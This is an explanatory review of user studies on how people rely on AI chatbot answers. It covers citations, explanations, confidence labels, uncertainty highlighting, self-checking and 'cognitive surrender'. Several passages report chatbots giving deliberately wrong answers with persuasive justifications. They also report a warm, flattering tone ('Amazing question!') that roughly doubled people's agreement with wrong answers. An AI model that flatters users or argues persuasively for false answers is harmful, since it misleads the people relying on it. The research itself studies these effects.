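In August 2024, Kim and colleagues asked 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. Participants answered each question while looking at a reply from "Theta", a fictitious chatbot that supposedly used technology similar to ChatGPT's. The researchers had prepared the replies and knew that four of the eight were wrong, but participants did not. Each reply came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither, and each participant saw one right and one wrong reply of each kind.

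| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Clicked a source when the answer was right | Clicked a source when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | – | – |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | – | – |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 28.2% | 27.9% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 25.0% | 22.1% |

Explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources without an explanation cut over-reliance from 78.2 to 68.2 per cent and under-reliance from 32.8 to 26.6 per cent. Since both errors fell, sources must have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

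When Theta gave neither an explanation nor sources, people accepted its wrong answers more often than its right ones. This happened because of how Kim and colleagues chose the questions. They took odd facts from two *National Geographic Kids* books, tried 32 questions on 50 people, and kept 12 that fewer than half got right. Most people's own guess on such questions is wrong, and Theta's wrong answer agrees with it. Some of the 78.2 per cent were therefore following their own hunch as much as Theta. Over-reliance could be much lower with ordinary questions, so the differences between the rows matter more than the percentages themselves.

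Which display serves people best depends on how often the AI is right. Theta was right half the time, and participants got 52.6 per cent correct with sources alone and 51.5 per cent with both sources and an explanation. If the AI were right nine times in ten and the acceptance rates in the table stayed the same, people would get 74.2 per cent right with both, 72.1 with an explanation alone, 69.2 with sources alone and 62.7 with neither. At those acceptance rates, sources alone beat the combination only if the AI is right less than about 57 per cent of the time. People might well accept more answers from a system that accurate, but the calculation is still a reason not to remove explanations based on the over-reliance column alone.

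### An explanation that contradicts its answer

One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. In the correct version of Theta's reply, the answer was no, because Brazil has roughly 213 million of the continent's approximately 440 million people, or 48 per cent. In the wrong version, the answer was yes, but the populations given were around 213 million for Brazil and around 430 million for the continent. Two thirds of 430 million is about 287 million, so these figures contradict the answer. Some participants discovered this by rough arithmetic, without opening a source.

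Three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction like this. In another, ChatGPT stated that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, then put skin at 64 per cent and the lungs at 83. The contradictions arose unintentionally when Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain why the wrong answer was correct.

People still accepted 69.7 per cent of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3 per cent when it was consistent. This comparison is less reliable than the one between rows of the table, because the contradictions appeared only in three particular questions. People may have been more willing to reject the claim about Brazil for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

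### What happened when people clicked

Kim and colleagues also compared the 318 cases in which participants clicked on a source with the 914 in which they had sources but didn't click. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked and 45 clicked every time they could.

When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked on a source answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who did not click and 19.5 per cent when no sources were shown. Participants who clicked were also more accurate when Theta was right, at 81.7 per cent compared with 74.8 per cent. They spent about two minutes on a question, twice as long as those who did not click.

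When people clicked on a source, they still accepted 63 per cent of the wrong answers, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Some may have missed the line that showed the answer was wrong. In other cases the sources may not have included such a line, because Kim and colleagues picked three at random from the five to ten that Perplexity supplied.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the benefit came from clicking. Over the whole experiment, people accepted 80.5 per cent of wrong answers without sources and 72.6 per cent with them, a fall of about 8 percentage points. If the people who clicked would otherwise have accepted wrong answers as often as everyone else, clicking accounts for about 4.4 of those points. The other 3.5 come from people who saw the links but didn't click them, and a difference that small could be due to chance.

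Participants again chose for themselves whether to click, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of clicking. Those who clicked may have been more careful and would have caught more of the errors anyway. Or they may have clicked when they found a question hardest, in which case the comparison underestimates how much clicking helps.

Participants who clicked also rated Theta's justification lower, as one would expect from the correlation between checking and distrust. On a seven-point scale, the gap was 0.25 points for right answers and 0.79 for wrong ones. Prior doubt could explain a gap of the same size in both cases, but the larger gap for wrong answers suggests that people also lowered their ratings because of what they read. People probably check because they already have doubts, and become more doubtful when the answer they check is wrong.

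### Labels on a screenshot

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested source labels alongside statements of how confident the AI is, both of which are supposed to help users. The paper appeared in October 2026 and also includes a survey of users. The experiment dates from June 2025 and had 5,151 participants, all American adults who used AI chatbots at least monthly.

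Each participant studied one phone screenshot for at least 30 seconds. It showed a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some saw a correct answer and others a wrong one. The wrong plant answer recommended watering every day, the wrong physics answer multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, and the wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice daily instead of 100 mg.

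The space below the answer was either blank or showed a row of source icons, a mark of high or low confidence, or source icons together with confident or doubtful wording. The confidence mark was a text label, a speech bubble, or a percentage (85% for high and 30% for low).

Participants could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, rating correct answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy on average and wrong answers 3.63. Expressed confidence affected ratings by the same amount. Among participants who saw an expression of confidence, high-confidence answers scored 3.77 and low-confidence answers 3.62. Warren and colleagues had assigned high and low confidence to both right and wrong answers, so a high-confidence label on a wrong answer could cancel out the small difference in ratings that correctness made.

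Answers with source icons got the highest accuracy rating, 3.79, but the differences from the other designs were not statistically significant once Warren and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. People trusted answers with source icons significantly more than answers with a percentage, but answers with either kind of label often did no better than answers without one.

Participants then learned whether the answer was right. After that, its correctness strongly affected their trust, and the type of label no longer did. Among those who had seen an expression of confidence, trust rose by 0.45 points on the five-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Labels have little reason to matter once people know the truth, so this result reveals little about everyday use, where nobody tells people whether an answer is right. The large drop does show that people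 cared about accuracy. They had rated wrong answers generously because they couldn't recognise them.

This experiment tested first impressions, since participants could not open the sources and had no decision to make. It suggests that merely seeing a source has a slight effect, but it can't show whether sources help people who use them.

### What users think "confidence" means

In March 2025, before the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI daily or weekly. All wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant, and several changed their interpretation during the interview.

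If an answer containing 20 statements were labelled "85% confident", some interviewees would take this to mean that the answer has an 85 per cent chance of being right. Others would think that 17 of the 20 statements are accurate, or that 17 come from the source the chatbot cites. Under the last interpretation, every statement could still be false if the source is bad. The label is meant to help users decide how much to check, but one interviewee thought that high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked its answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

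Most of the interviewees preferred percentages to words because numbers seemed more exact. In the experiment, however, participants trusted answers with percentages the least, so people's preference for a design is a poor guide to how they will respond to it. Participants may have trusted these answers less because "30%" looks worse than "low confidence".

Interviewees also had mixed feelings about sources. One said that a link makes it seem as if the system "actually went in and did research", the reassurance that Ding and colleagues predicted. Another would click on a source, but probably not if she was in a rush. Some had followed links to websites that did not exist. Interviewees liked designs that displayed the relevant excerpt, because they wouldn't have to look for it themselves. Eight people under 30 can't represent users in general, but their answers show that a single measurement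 can reflect several different reactions to sources.

### How links can raise trust and reduce over-reliance

Kim and colleagues' participants accepted wrong answers less often when the answers came with sources, even though they rated the justification for those answers higher, at 3.90 out of 7 against 2.81 without sources. The average opinion of an answer can improve while acceptance falls, because most readers see the links and think a little better of the answer, while a minority open them and some of those change their minds.

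Whether links increase or reduce over-reliance depends on which is larger, the effect of seeing them or the effect of reading the sources. Suppose people accept 80 per cent of wrong answers without links, and seeing links raises this to 84 per cent. If they open a source in a quarter of cases, and reading it dissuades 22 per cent of those who would otherwise have accepted the answer, they end up accepting 79.4 per cent of wrong answers, slightly fewer than without links. If they open a source in only a tenth of cases, they accept 82.2 per cent, more than without links. The 22 per cent figure is roughly the proportion in Kim and colleagues' data, if the people who clicked were otherwise typical.

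Over-reliance also depends on the quality of the sources. If readers still open a source in a quarter of cases, but a third of the sources don't expose the error, over-reliance is 80.9 per cent, slightly higher than with no links. A page that repeats the error would do more damage, because it would reassure the readers who checked.

Kim and colleagues warn that junk sources or broken links would presumably not help, and might make matters worse. Ordinary citations are less dependable than those in their experiment. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined 761,495 citations in answers from ten AI models with web search and found that 30.6 per cent distorted their source. That is far higher than the 11 per cent of claims found to be unsupported in Google's Overviews, partly because Seo and colleagues judged each citation separately and on a graded scale, whereas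 the Overviews audit accepted a claim if any cited page supported it. Still, the benefit that Kim and colleagues found is probably close to the best that plain links can achieve if people click them at the same rate.

Experiments published in 2026 vary these designs and suggest that it helps to put the evidence where people can see it. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports two experiments on chatbots that analyse data, in which a citation leads to a window with the steps and results of the analysis. In one, people judged correct claims to be more accurate when they saw citations than when they saw no explanation. In the other, people judged incorrect claims to be less accurate when they saw citations than when they saw either no explanation or the computer code. Together, these results match the pattern Kim and colleagues found for sources,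 although the experiments measured how accurate people thought a claim was, not whether they accepted it.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30 per cent of the details were wrong. For an article on a bird that Scottish conservationists are trying to save, the wrong answer placed the study in Alberta, Canada. Participants saw either the whole article, the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, or an explanation written by a language model. They worked faster with the paragraphs than with the whole article, and were about as accurate. They also worked quickly with the explanations, but missed more errors.

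That agrees with what Kim and colleagues found about explanations, though Irons and colleagues made theirs unusually dangerous by instructing the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. The paragraphs also had a weakness, because the software chose them for their similarity to the answer and could miss a passage showing that the answer was incomplete. Irons and colleagues suggest that showing the whole article may be safer for complicated answers.

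In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants could open two documents in the same window as the AI's verdict. Of the 208 participants, 64 per cent opened both documents for every claim and only three never opened any. Written explanations made participants less likely to open every document. Without an explanation, 83 per cent did so, compared with 55 to 57 per cent of those who had one.

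Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4 per cent of the time when it was right and 35.7 per cent when it was wrong, a far wider gap than in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The wider gap can't be attributed to the documents alone, because every participant had access to them and there was no comparison group without them. Participants who didn't use the verdict only had to ask for more research, which is easier than committing to the opposite answer. The researchers had also told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable, an assurance that chatbot users don't get.

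## Experiments in which people could check for themselves

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can usually search the web, ask another chatbot or rephrase the question. In several experiments, participants were free to do this. Many never checked anything, while others checked every answer. In the one experiment that logged the web pages people opened, those who opened more were no more accurate, partly because a search can turn up the same mistake the chatbot made.

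### An answer on the screen takes the place of a search

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Impact of Large Language Models’ Uncertainty Expression on User Reliance*, gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions in September 2023 and let them use any resources they liked. Most also saw answers, with links, that Microsoft's Copilot had written two months earlier. The researchers picked the questions so that half of these answers were wrong. A comparison group of 114 saw no AI answers.

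People without the AI reported searching the internet for 93 per cent of the questions, compared with 19 per cent for those who saw Copilot's answers without any added expression of doubt. Right answers from the AI raised accuracy from 77.9 to 88.5 per cent, but wrong ones lowered it from 64.7 to 33.0 per cent. The loss was three times the gain, so at these rates people are better off with the AI only if it is right at least three quarters of the time. Google's Overviews, which were 91 per cent accurate in Oumi's latest test, would meet that threshold. But people in this experiment accepted two thirds of the wrong answers, although they could have checked them with a search engine.

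Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, measured how much time people save with AI search and what they lose by using it. In spring 2023, they asked 90 people to pick, from each of five pairs of SUVs, the delivery vehicle with more cargo space relative to its length. Some used an ordinary search engine. Others used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences and gave no links. For the Toyota 4Runner, in the fifth pair, the tool tended to report the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, so the 4Runner looked like the smaller vehicle when it was the roomier one.

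| | Ordinary search | AI search |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Searches per decision | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct on the first four pairs | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct on the fifth pair | 93% | 47% |

The difference on the first four pairs could easily be chance, but the difference on the fifth is large. All 51 people with the AI tool chose in line with the figures it gave them. The 24 who got accurate figures chose correctly, and the 27 who got wrong ones did not. None of the 27 went back to ask about a particular vehicle or measurement. Most of those who asked once and got a wrong answer had pasted the whole question into the tool. All 11 people who ran four or more searches got accurate figures.

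Suppose a buyer makes 100 decisions like these, of which 5 are as easy to get wrong as the one about the 4Runner. With AI search she saves three hours and makes about 2.3 more mistakes, or one for every 78 minutes saved. That is worthwhile if she is choosing toasters but not if she is choosing vans. She can't judge the trade-off, though, if she doesn't notice the mistakes, and the participants apparently didn't. Those who used the AI tool rated its results as highly for reliability as users of ordinary search rated theirs.

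The researchers expected participants to stay with the tool they had, so the AI group could check an answer only by asking the AI another question. Some of them would probably have caught the error with links or a second tab.

### People who always check and people who never do

People's reports of their own searching are unreliable. In the medical quiz, participants who saw AI answers said they had used the linked sources for about two thirds of the questions, but clicked a link for only about one third. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) therefore had 199 people install a browser extension that logged the pages they opened.

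Each participant answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which man-eating animal has killed the most people. A chatbot's answer, with working links, was already on the screen for each question. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. For the man-eater question, the right answer was the Champawat tigress and the wrong one was the mosquito, which kills far more people but doesn't eat them. Participants could message the chatbot, press a button that opened a Google search, or go anywhere else on the web.

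Eighty-two people consulted ordinary web pages, not chatbots or AI summaries, for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. The other 54 checked some answers this way and not others, as someone with calibrated trust would. Afterwards, 115 people said they checked only under certain conditions, about twice as many as appeared to do so in the log.

People were no more likely to check the chatbot's answer by opening an ordinary page when the answer was wrong than when it was right. Whether they checked depended almost entirely on the person and hardly at all on the question.

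Participants rarely used the chatbot's own links, which accounted for 1 per cent of their visits to ordinary pages, or roughly 20 out of 2,000. The search button probably drew some people away from the links, and the log counts Google results pages as ordinary pages. Still, more than two thirds of participants looked at an ordinary page at least once, so recording only clicks on citations would have wrongly suggested that hardly anyone checked.

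Some of the 63 may have had good reason not to check. A right answer earned a bonus of 10p, and the chatbot was wrong half the time, so a perfect check was worth 5p on average. At the experiment's rate of £12.50 an hour, that is the pay for about 14 seconds of work. People with their own money or health at stake might check more.

The sample is also unusual, because most people who started the survey left when they learned about the extension. But Yazan and colleagues removed people who had rushed through and agreed with the chatbot every time, so the true share who never check may be higher than 63 in 199.

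Participants who expressed more trust in chatbots were much less likely to open ordinary pages. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as if it existed before the quiz, but they measured it afterward. Someone who has just found three mistakes in a chatbot's answers will naturally report less trust in it, so cause and effect could run either way, as in the experiments on citations.

### What went with right answers

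Using a second AI, either another chatbot or a search engine's AI summary, predicted whether people chose correctly, but the number of ordinary web pages they opened did not. Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting other AI tools as a strategy.

The study's own figures give only weak support for the idea that consulting a second AI makes people more accurate. People who generally used a second AI more were more accurate than those who used it less. But individuals were no more accurate on the questions where they used it more than usual, which is where we would expect to see a benefit if the second AI were helping. Perhaps careful people both consult more tools and read the question more closely. The association was also clear only when the first chatbot was right, and was too weak to distinguish from chance when it was wrong. So a second AI may have reassured people about right answers without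 helping them catch wrong ones.

Chatbot literacy had the opposite pattern. Yazan and colleagues measured it by asking people how well they understood seven terms, including "hallucination", "prompt" and "retrieval-augmented generation". Literacy made no detectable difference when the chatbot was right, but when it was wrong, people one standard deviation above the average had about 50 per cent better odds of finding the right answer. They did not check significantly more often, so Yazan and colleagues think they were better at judging what they found. That is plausible, but familiarity with jargon may be a sign of general experience with computers, and the result doesn't show that teaching people the terms would help.

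The experiment also found under-reliance. Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot tended to reject its answer, whether it was right or wrong. Their decision was more closely tied to this belief than to the answer's correctness. However, they gave their opinion of the difficulty after choosing, so some may have called a question too hard because they had already decided the chatbot was wrong.

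When asked how they decided, 31 people said they distrusted chatbots by default and 19 said they trusted them. One person who distrusted them said the chatbots "were mostly wrong", which was only a slight exaggeration in this experiment. The same suspicion would be a mistake with a tool that is right nine times in ten.

### A friendly tone

Yazan and colleagues gave half their participants a warm chatbot and the other half a neutral one. Both gave the same information, but the warm one opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the subject further. Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer. Only seven participants mentioned the tone when explaining their choices, and four of them said it put them off.

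Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect on wrong answers because the effect on right answers narrowly missed statistical significance. But the two estimates are almost the same size, so warmth probably makes people more likely to agree with the chatbot in general. Warmth did not measurably reduce accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong. Those questions had four options, so some people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer will have picked another wrong one.

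Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify* (2026), found a similar effect with 477 people who thought they were trying out a new health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and got false information back, for instance that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People trusted the assistant more when it was more conversational. Liao and Sundar say this is because a conversational style weakens the usual prejudice that machines are mechanical and incapable of judgement. That prejudice is useful when the machine is wrong, as it always was in this experiment.

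### Why a check can fail

Many participants in Yazan and colleagues' study said they looked for agreement between sources. But they had seen the chatbot's answer first, so they were often looking for something that agreed with it. Kim, Liao and colleagues quote a participant who read only the titles of the links and, if a title gave the same answer as the AI, "assumed it was the right answer".

Agreement is good evidence only when the sources would not make the same mistake. Suppose a chatbot is right 80 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent of web pages agree with it when it is right. If only 10 per cent of pages repeat its errors, finding a page that agrees raises the chance that the answer is right from 80 to 97 per cent. If 60 per cent of pages repeat its errors, the chance rises only to 84 per cent.

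The second case is closer to the quiz. For each question, Yazan and colleagues had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer in search results. One question asked which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The right answer was Colombia, but the chatbot said Venezuela, and a Wikipedia list also put Venezuela ahead. A participant who checked that page would have become more confident in the wrong answer. This choice of questions is probably a large part of why opening more pages didn't help. It might have helped with questions whose answers web pages agree on.

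Opening more pages makes a reader more likely to accept a chatbot's mistake if she stops at the first page that agrees with it. Suppose 3 pages in 10 repeat the mistake. A reader who opens one page has a 30 per cent chance of finding false confirmation. If she opens up to three pages but stops at the first that agrees with the chatbot, the chance rises to 66 per cent. If she reads all three and goes with the majority, the chance falls to 22 per cent.

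The words people search with can also lead them back to the error. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) asked Americans to judge whether recent news articles were true. Professional fact-checkers decided which articles were false. In five experiments, all run before Google put AI answers above its results, prompting people to search online raised the share who rated false articles as true by 5.7 to 10.7 percentage points.

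In one of the five, people judged an article, searched and then judged it again. Of those who had called a false article false, 17.6 per cent changed their answer to true, while 5.8 per cent of those who had believed it changed their answer to false. The effect was about as large for articles published three to six months earlier, which fact-checkers had had time to check.

Aslett and colleagues logged searches in their last experiment. About 9 per cent consisted of the headline or web address of the article being checked, and 77 per cent of these returned at least one unreliable news site, compared with 21 per cent of other searches. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches that included "famine" without "engineered" returned no unreliable sites, but 63 per cent of those with the full phrase did, because reputable publishers don't use it. Someone who pastes a chatbot's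 sentence into a search engine may also get unreliable sites, especially if only sources that make the same mistake use that wording.

In the first experiment, searching raised belief in false articles by 5.7 points and in true ones by 7.2, which suggests that people became more willing to believe whatever they had looked up. When people had given an opinion before searching, belief rose more for false articles (7.1 points) than for true ones (2.1 points). People whose search results came only from very reliable sites became neither more nor less likely to believe false articles.

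Searching can help people recognize misinformation. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched the internet, and their average rating of the videos' credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They had not found the videos very credible to begin with, and by then there was plenty of sound information about the pandemic online. Both probably made it easier for a search to help them judge the videos correctly.

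Asking the same chatbot again is the most doubtful check, since it may draw on the same training and the same pages. In Yazan and colleagues' study, more trusting participants preferred asking again to looking elsewhere. Yet people were slightly more accurate on questions where they sent the chatbot more messages than they usually did. This is probably because the researchers had set the first answer in advance, while later replies came from a live model that could search the web and correct it. Ordinary users don't have this advantage, because their first answer also comes from the live model. They may still learn something by splitting the question into parts, since the SUV tool usually went wrong when people asked it for the whole comparison at once.

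### Warnings, buttons and side panels

Liao and Sundar also tested ways of getting people to check. Some participants saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had a button for checking whether evidence backed the answer, and some of them had to use it. The rest had neither. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, an article from Penn State University, reports that trust fell only among people who pressed the button, so the warning icon alone did not lower it. Nearly half of those who could choose whether to press the button did so.

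The result for the compulsory button is more informative because the researchers decided at random who had to press it. It is therefore better evidence than the citation experiments that checking itself lowers belief in a false answer. But since every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether the button helps people tell true answers from false ones.

Half of the participants pressed the optional button, whereas Ding and colleagues' participants hovered over a link on only a tenth of answers. The comparison is rough, since one figure counts people and the other counts answers, and people are more likely to doubt a single startling claim about cancer than ten answers to their own questions. Even so, pressing a button to have a claim checked takes less effort than reading a linked page.

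Where the sources appear on the screen may matter too. In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) had 372 people use an AI assistant to research and write a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care. The assistant showed its sources in one of four ways: a list that people had to open, a list at the end of each reply, a card that appeared when they hovered over a citation, or a sidebar that placed each source beside the sentence citing it.

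The hover cards made it easy to look at a source without losing your place. The sidebar was more useful when there were many citations, and its users then scored higher for critical thinking and for combining evidence. An automated system gave those scores. Unlike most chatbot users, the participants had a reason to look at sources, because they all had to cite at least four. He and Liu's results are more relevant to how well people use evidence once they are looking at it than to whether they catch mistakes.

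### Marking the doubtful parts

A warning that applies to every answer doesn't help people decide which ones to check. An AI can instead express doubt about particular answers. In the medical quiz, some participants saw a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" at the start of half of Copilot's answers. The researchers chose those answers at random, so the phrase was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

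First-person expressions of doubt still affected accuracy when participants could check for themselves. When the AI was wrong, participants' accuracy was 52.0 per cent if its answer began with such a phrase and 43.6 per cent if it didn't. When the AI was right, accuracy was 89.2 per cent with the phrase and 92.2 per cent without. That is a net gain if the AI is wrong half the time. If it is right nine times in ten, adding the phrase to 100 answers at random would lead to 0.8 more correct responses where the AI was wrong and 2.7 fewer where it was right. A version without "I", such as "It's not clear, but it seems like", reduced accuracy more when the AI was right, from 94.8 to 83.1 per cent.

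Expressions of doubt should be much more effective if they appear beside the actual mistakes. Spatharioti and colleagues tested something close to this in a second experiment, with 120 people and three pairs of SUVs. They used GPT-3, an older model, because its output included the probability of each piece of text. Their tool coloured a measurement red if the model had given it a probability of 50 per cent or less. One group saw only the red marks, another also saw green marks on the more probable figures, and a third saw plain text.

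On the third pair, where the tool's first reply was likely to be wrong, 26 per cent of people with plain text chose correctly, compared with 53 per cent of those with red marks and 58 per cent of those with red and green. The colours worked because they led people to ask again. Among people with colours who began by asking for the whole comparison, 5 out of 24 followed up on the second pair, where the answer was right, and 15 out of 31 followed up on the third. Of the 19 people with plain text who began the same way, only 2 ever followed up. The colours made no clear difference to how reliable people thought the tool was.

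This is close to what Lee and See call resolution, since people checked more when the answer was more likely to be wrong. But the researchers made the task unusually favourable. They gave the model the correct measurements for everything except the first question about the third pair, so the red marks fell mostly on real errors, and anyone who asked again got the right figures. Even then, more than 40 per cent of people who saw the colours chose the wrong vehicle.

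Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tried a more realistic version in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They gave 192 people with university degrees eight hard medical questions, with links and a Google search panel beside each answer. Half the answers were wrong. The measures of uncertainty came from GPT-4o mini, which also wrote the answers. Language models are often confident when they are wrong, and the researchers did not select answers for which the measures were accurate.

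One group saw a single bar showing how uncertain the model was about the whole answer. A second group saw the words shaded in red, with darker shades for words to which the model had assigned a lower probability. A third group saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, each with an uncertainty score. The rest saw no information about uncertainty.

None of the displays made people more accurate. The shaded words raised agreement with the AI to 73.0 per cent, compared with 67.4 per cent without a display. Acceptance rose by about six points for right and wrong answers alike, so people were no better at telling them apart. One likely reason is that a word's probability does not reliably show whether a sentence is true. A model may split probability between "large" and "big" while giving a false dose a high probability. In the SUV experiment, the colours marked only measurements,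 where a low probability is more likely to reflect uncertainty about the fact itself.

The diagram led people to check less. They clicked a link on 32 per cent of questions, compared with 56 per cent without a display, and searched on 25 per cent, compared with 34. Villavicencio and colleagues warn that it steered people away from independent checking. But people with the diagram also checked right answers less often than wrong ones, which people without a display did not do to any significant extent, and the two groups were about equally accurate (64.6 per cent with the diagram and 65.7 without). The diagram may therefore mainly have led people to skip checks that would not have helped them. However, the researchers had chosen questions that are hard to look up, and skipping checks might reduce accuracy more on easier ones.

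The diagram did lower people's confidence in their own final answers, from 4.25 to 3.96 on a five-point scale. About a third of those answers were wrong in every group, so the small drop in confidence was probably justified.

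## Experiments on confidence and on trust carried too far

An AI's answer can change how sure people are as well as what they decide. In experiments with puzzles and film trivia, people who could consult a chatbot became more confident even though many of its answers were wrong. Other experiments suggest that people who see an AI do well at one task expect too much of it at another.

### Puzzles with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

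In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20.

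In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had a chatbot beside each puzzle that they could use if they wanted. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. The table shows how many puzzles people solved, along with the results of the third experiment, which added pay and feedback for some participants.

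| | First experiment | Third, no pay or feedback | Third, pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| AI available and right | 71.0% | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 31.5% | 30.7% | 45.5% |

People in the first experiment consulted the chatbot on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. Some would have made the same mistake without it, because people working alone got 54.2 per cent of the puzzles wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to think of themselves.

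At the end, participants rated their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. The average was 65.3 without the chatbot and 77.0 with it. Part of this difference was justified, because people with the chatbot solved about 51 per cent of the puzzles, 5 points more than people who worked alone, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. But if the ratings are read as estimates of the percentage of puzzles solved, they were about 20 points too high without the chatbot and 26 points too high with it.

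People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not noticeably less confident. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after every puzzle, and they were about as sure when the chatbot had been wrong as when it had been right. They were still more likely to be right on the puzzles where they felt surer.

The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle they did without AI, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, the limit cut accuracy from 80.0 to 71.3 per cent when the chatbot was right and from 20.4 to 12.1 per cent when it was wrong. People therefore did much better with a correct chatbot and 30 seconds than with no chatbot and no time limit. They followed about the same share of the chatbot's wrong answers with the limit (72.3 per cent)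 as without it (74.6 per cent), but those who rejected a wrong answer had less time to find the right one.

### What pay and feedback changed

In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned straight away whether they were right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent among the other participants, and accepted 92.2 per cent of its right answers, compared with 87.6. The share of right answers they accepted was about 35 points higher than the share of wrong ones, compared with about 8 points higher among the other participants. They were therefore better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which a general warning that makes people reject more of everything does not achieve.

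The experiment combined pay and feedback, so it can't show which of them helped. This matters because an employer can easily reward accuracy, but a chatbot user can't get immediate feedback on a question whose answer nobody has checked.

Participants still did worse when the chatbot was wrong than when they worked alone. Those with pay and feedback solved 64.2 per cent of the puzzles they did alone but only 45.5 per cent of those on which the chatbot was wrong, a drop of 19 percentage points. For the others, the drop was 12 points. Each person did only one puzzle alone, so the difference between the two drops could be due to chance. If it is real, a plausible explanation is that people who try harder solve more puzzles by themselves, so they have more right answers to lose when the chatbot misleads them.

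### Is AI a third system of thought?

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, because people let an answer they have barely examined override their own intuition or reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but stays in charge of the reasoning, as when a shopper adds up prices on a calculator. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of risks, distinguishes the two by whether the AI's output supports the user's judgement or replaces it.

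To explain surrender, Shaw and Nave propose adding System 3 to the fast System 1 and the slow System 2. System 3 is the AI, which runs outside the brain, works automatically from data and responds to what the user does. They describe several routes to an answer. Someone who glances at a puzzle, asks the chatbot and copies its reply has surrendered. Someone who thinks first, then asks and compares the two answers has offloaded. Someone who pastes in the question without reading it is on what they call autopilot.

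Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where both researchers work, claims that System 3 influences today's decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Results from seven puzzles, each presented with a chatbot, cannot establish this, and there are several reasons to doubt that explaining them requires a third system.

Shaw and Nave count a case as surrender when someone consults the chatbot, gets a wrong answer and follows it. If the person rejects the wrong answer and finds the right one, they count it as offloading. By this measure, 73.2 per cent of cases across the three experiments were surrender and 19.7 per cent were offloading. But the surrender figure includes people who reached the same wrong answer on their own, such as someone who works through the bat-and-ball puzzle, gets 10 cents and then sees that the chatbot agrees. It also leaves out people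 who copy a right answer without reading the explanation. A measure of surrender would have to record how much people scrutinised the answer, and following a mistake is only a rough sign of that.

Two systems may also be enough to explain this deference. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students, argues that repeatedly handing problems to an AI creates a new System 1 habit, so that students turn to the chatbot as automatically as they might once have guessed. Shaw and Nave meant their third experiment to help separate surrender from such a mental shortcut. They reasoned that if people defer because they think the AI is accurate, seeing its errors should weaken their deference. It did, and people rejected wrong answers twice as often. Shaw and Nave emphasise that much of the deference remained, but seven puzzles could easily be too few to break a habit.

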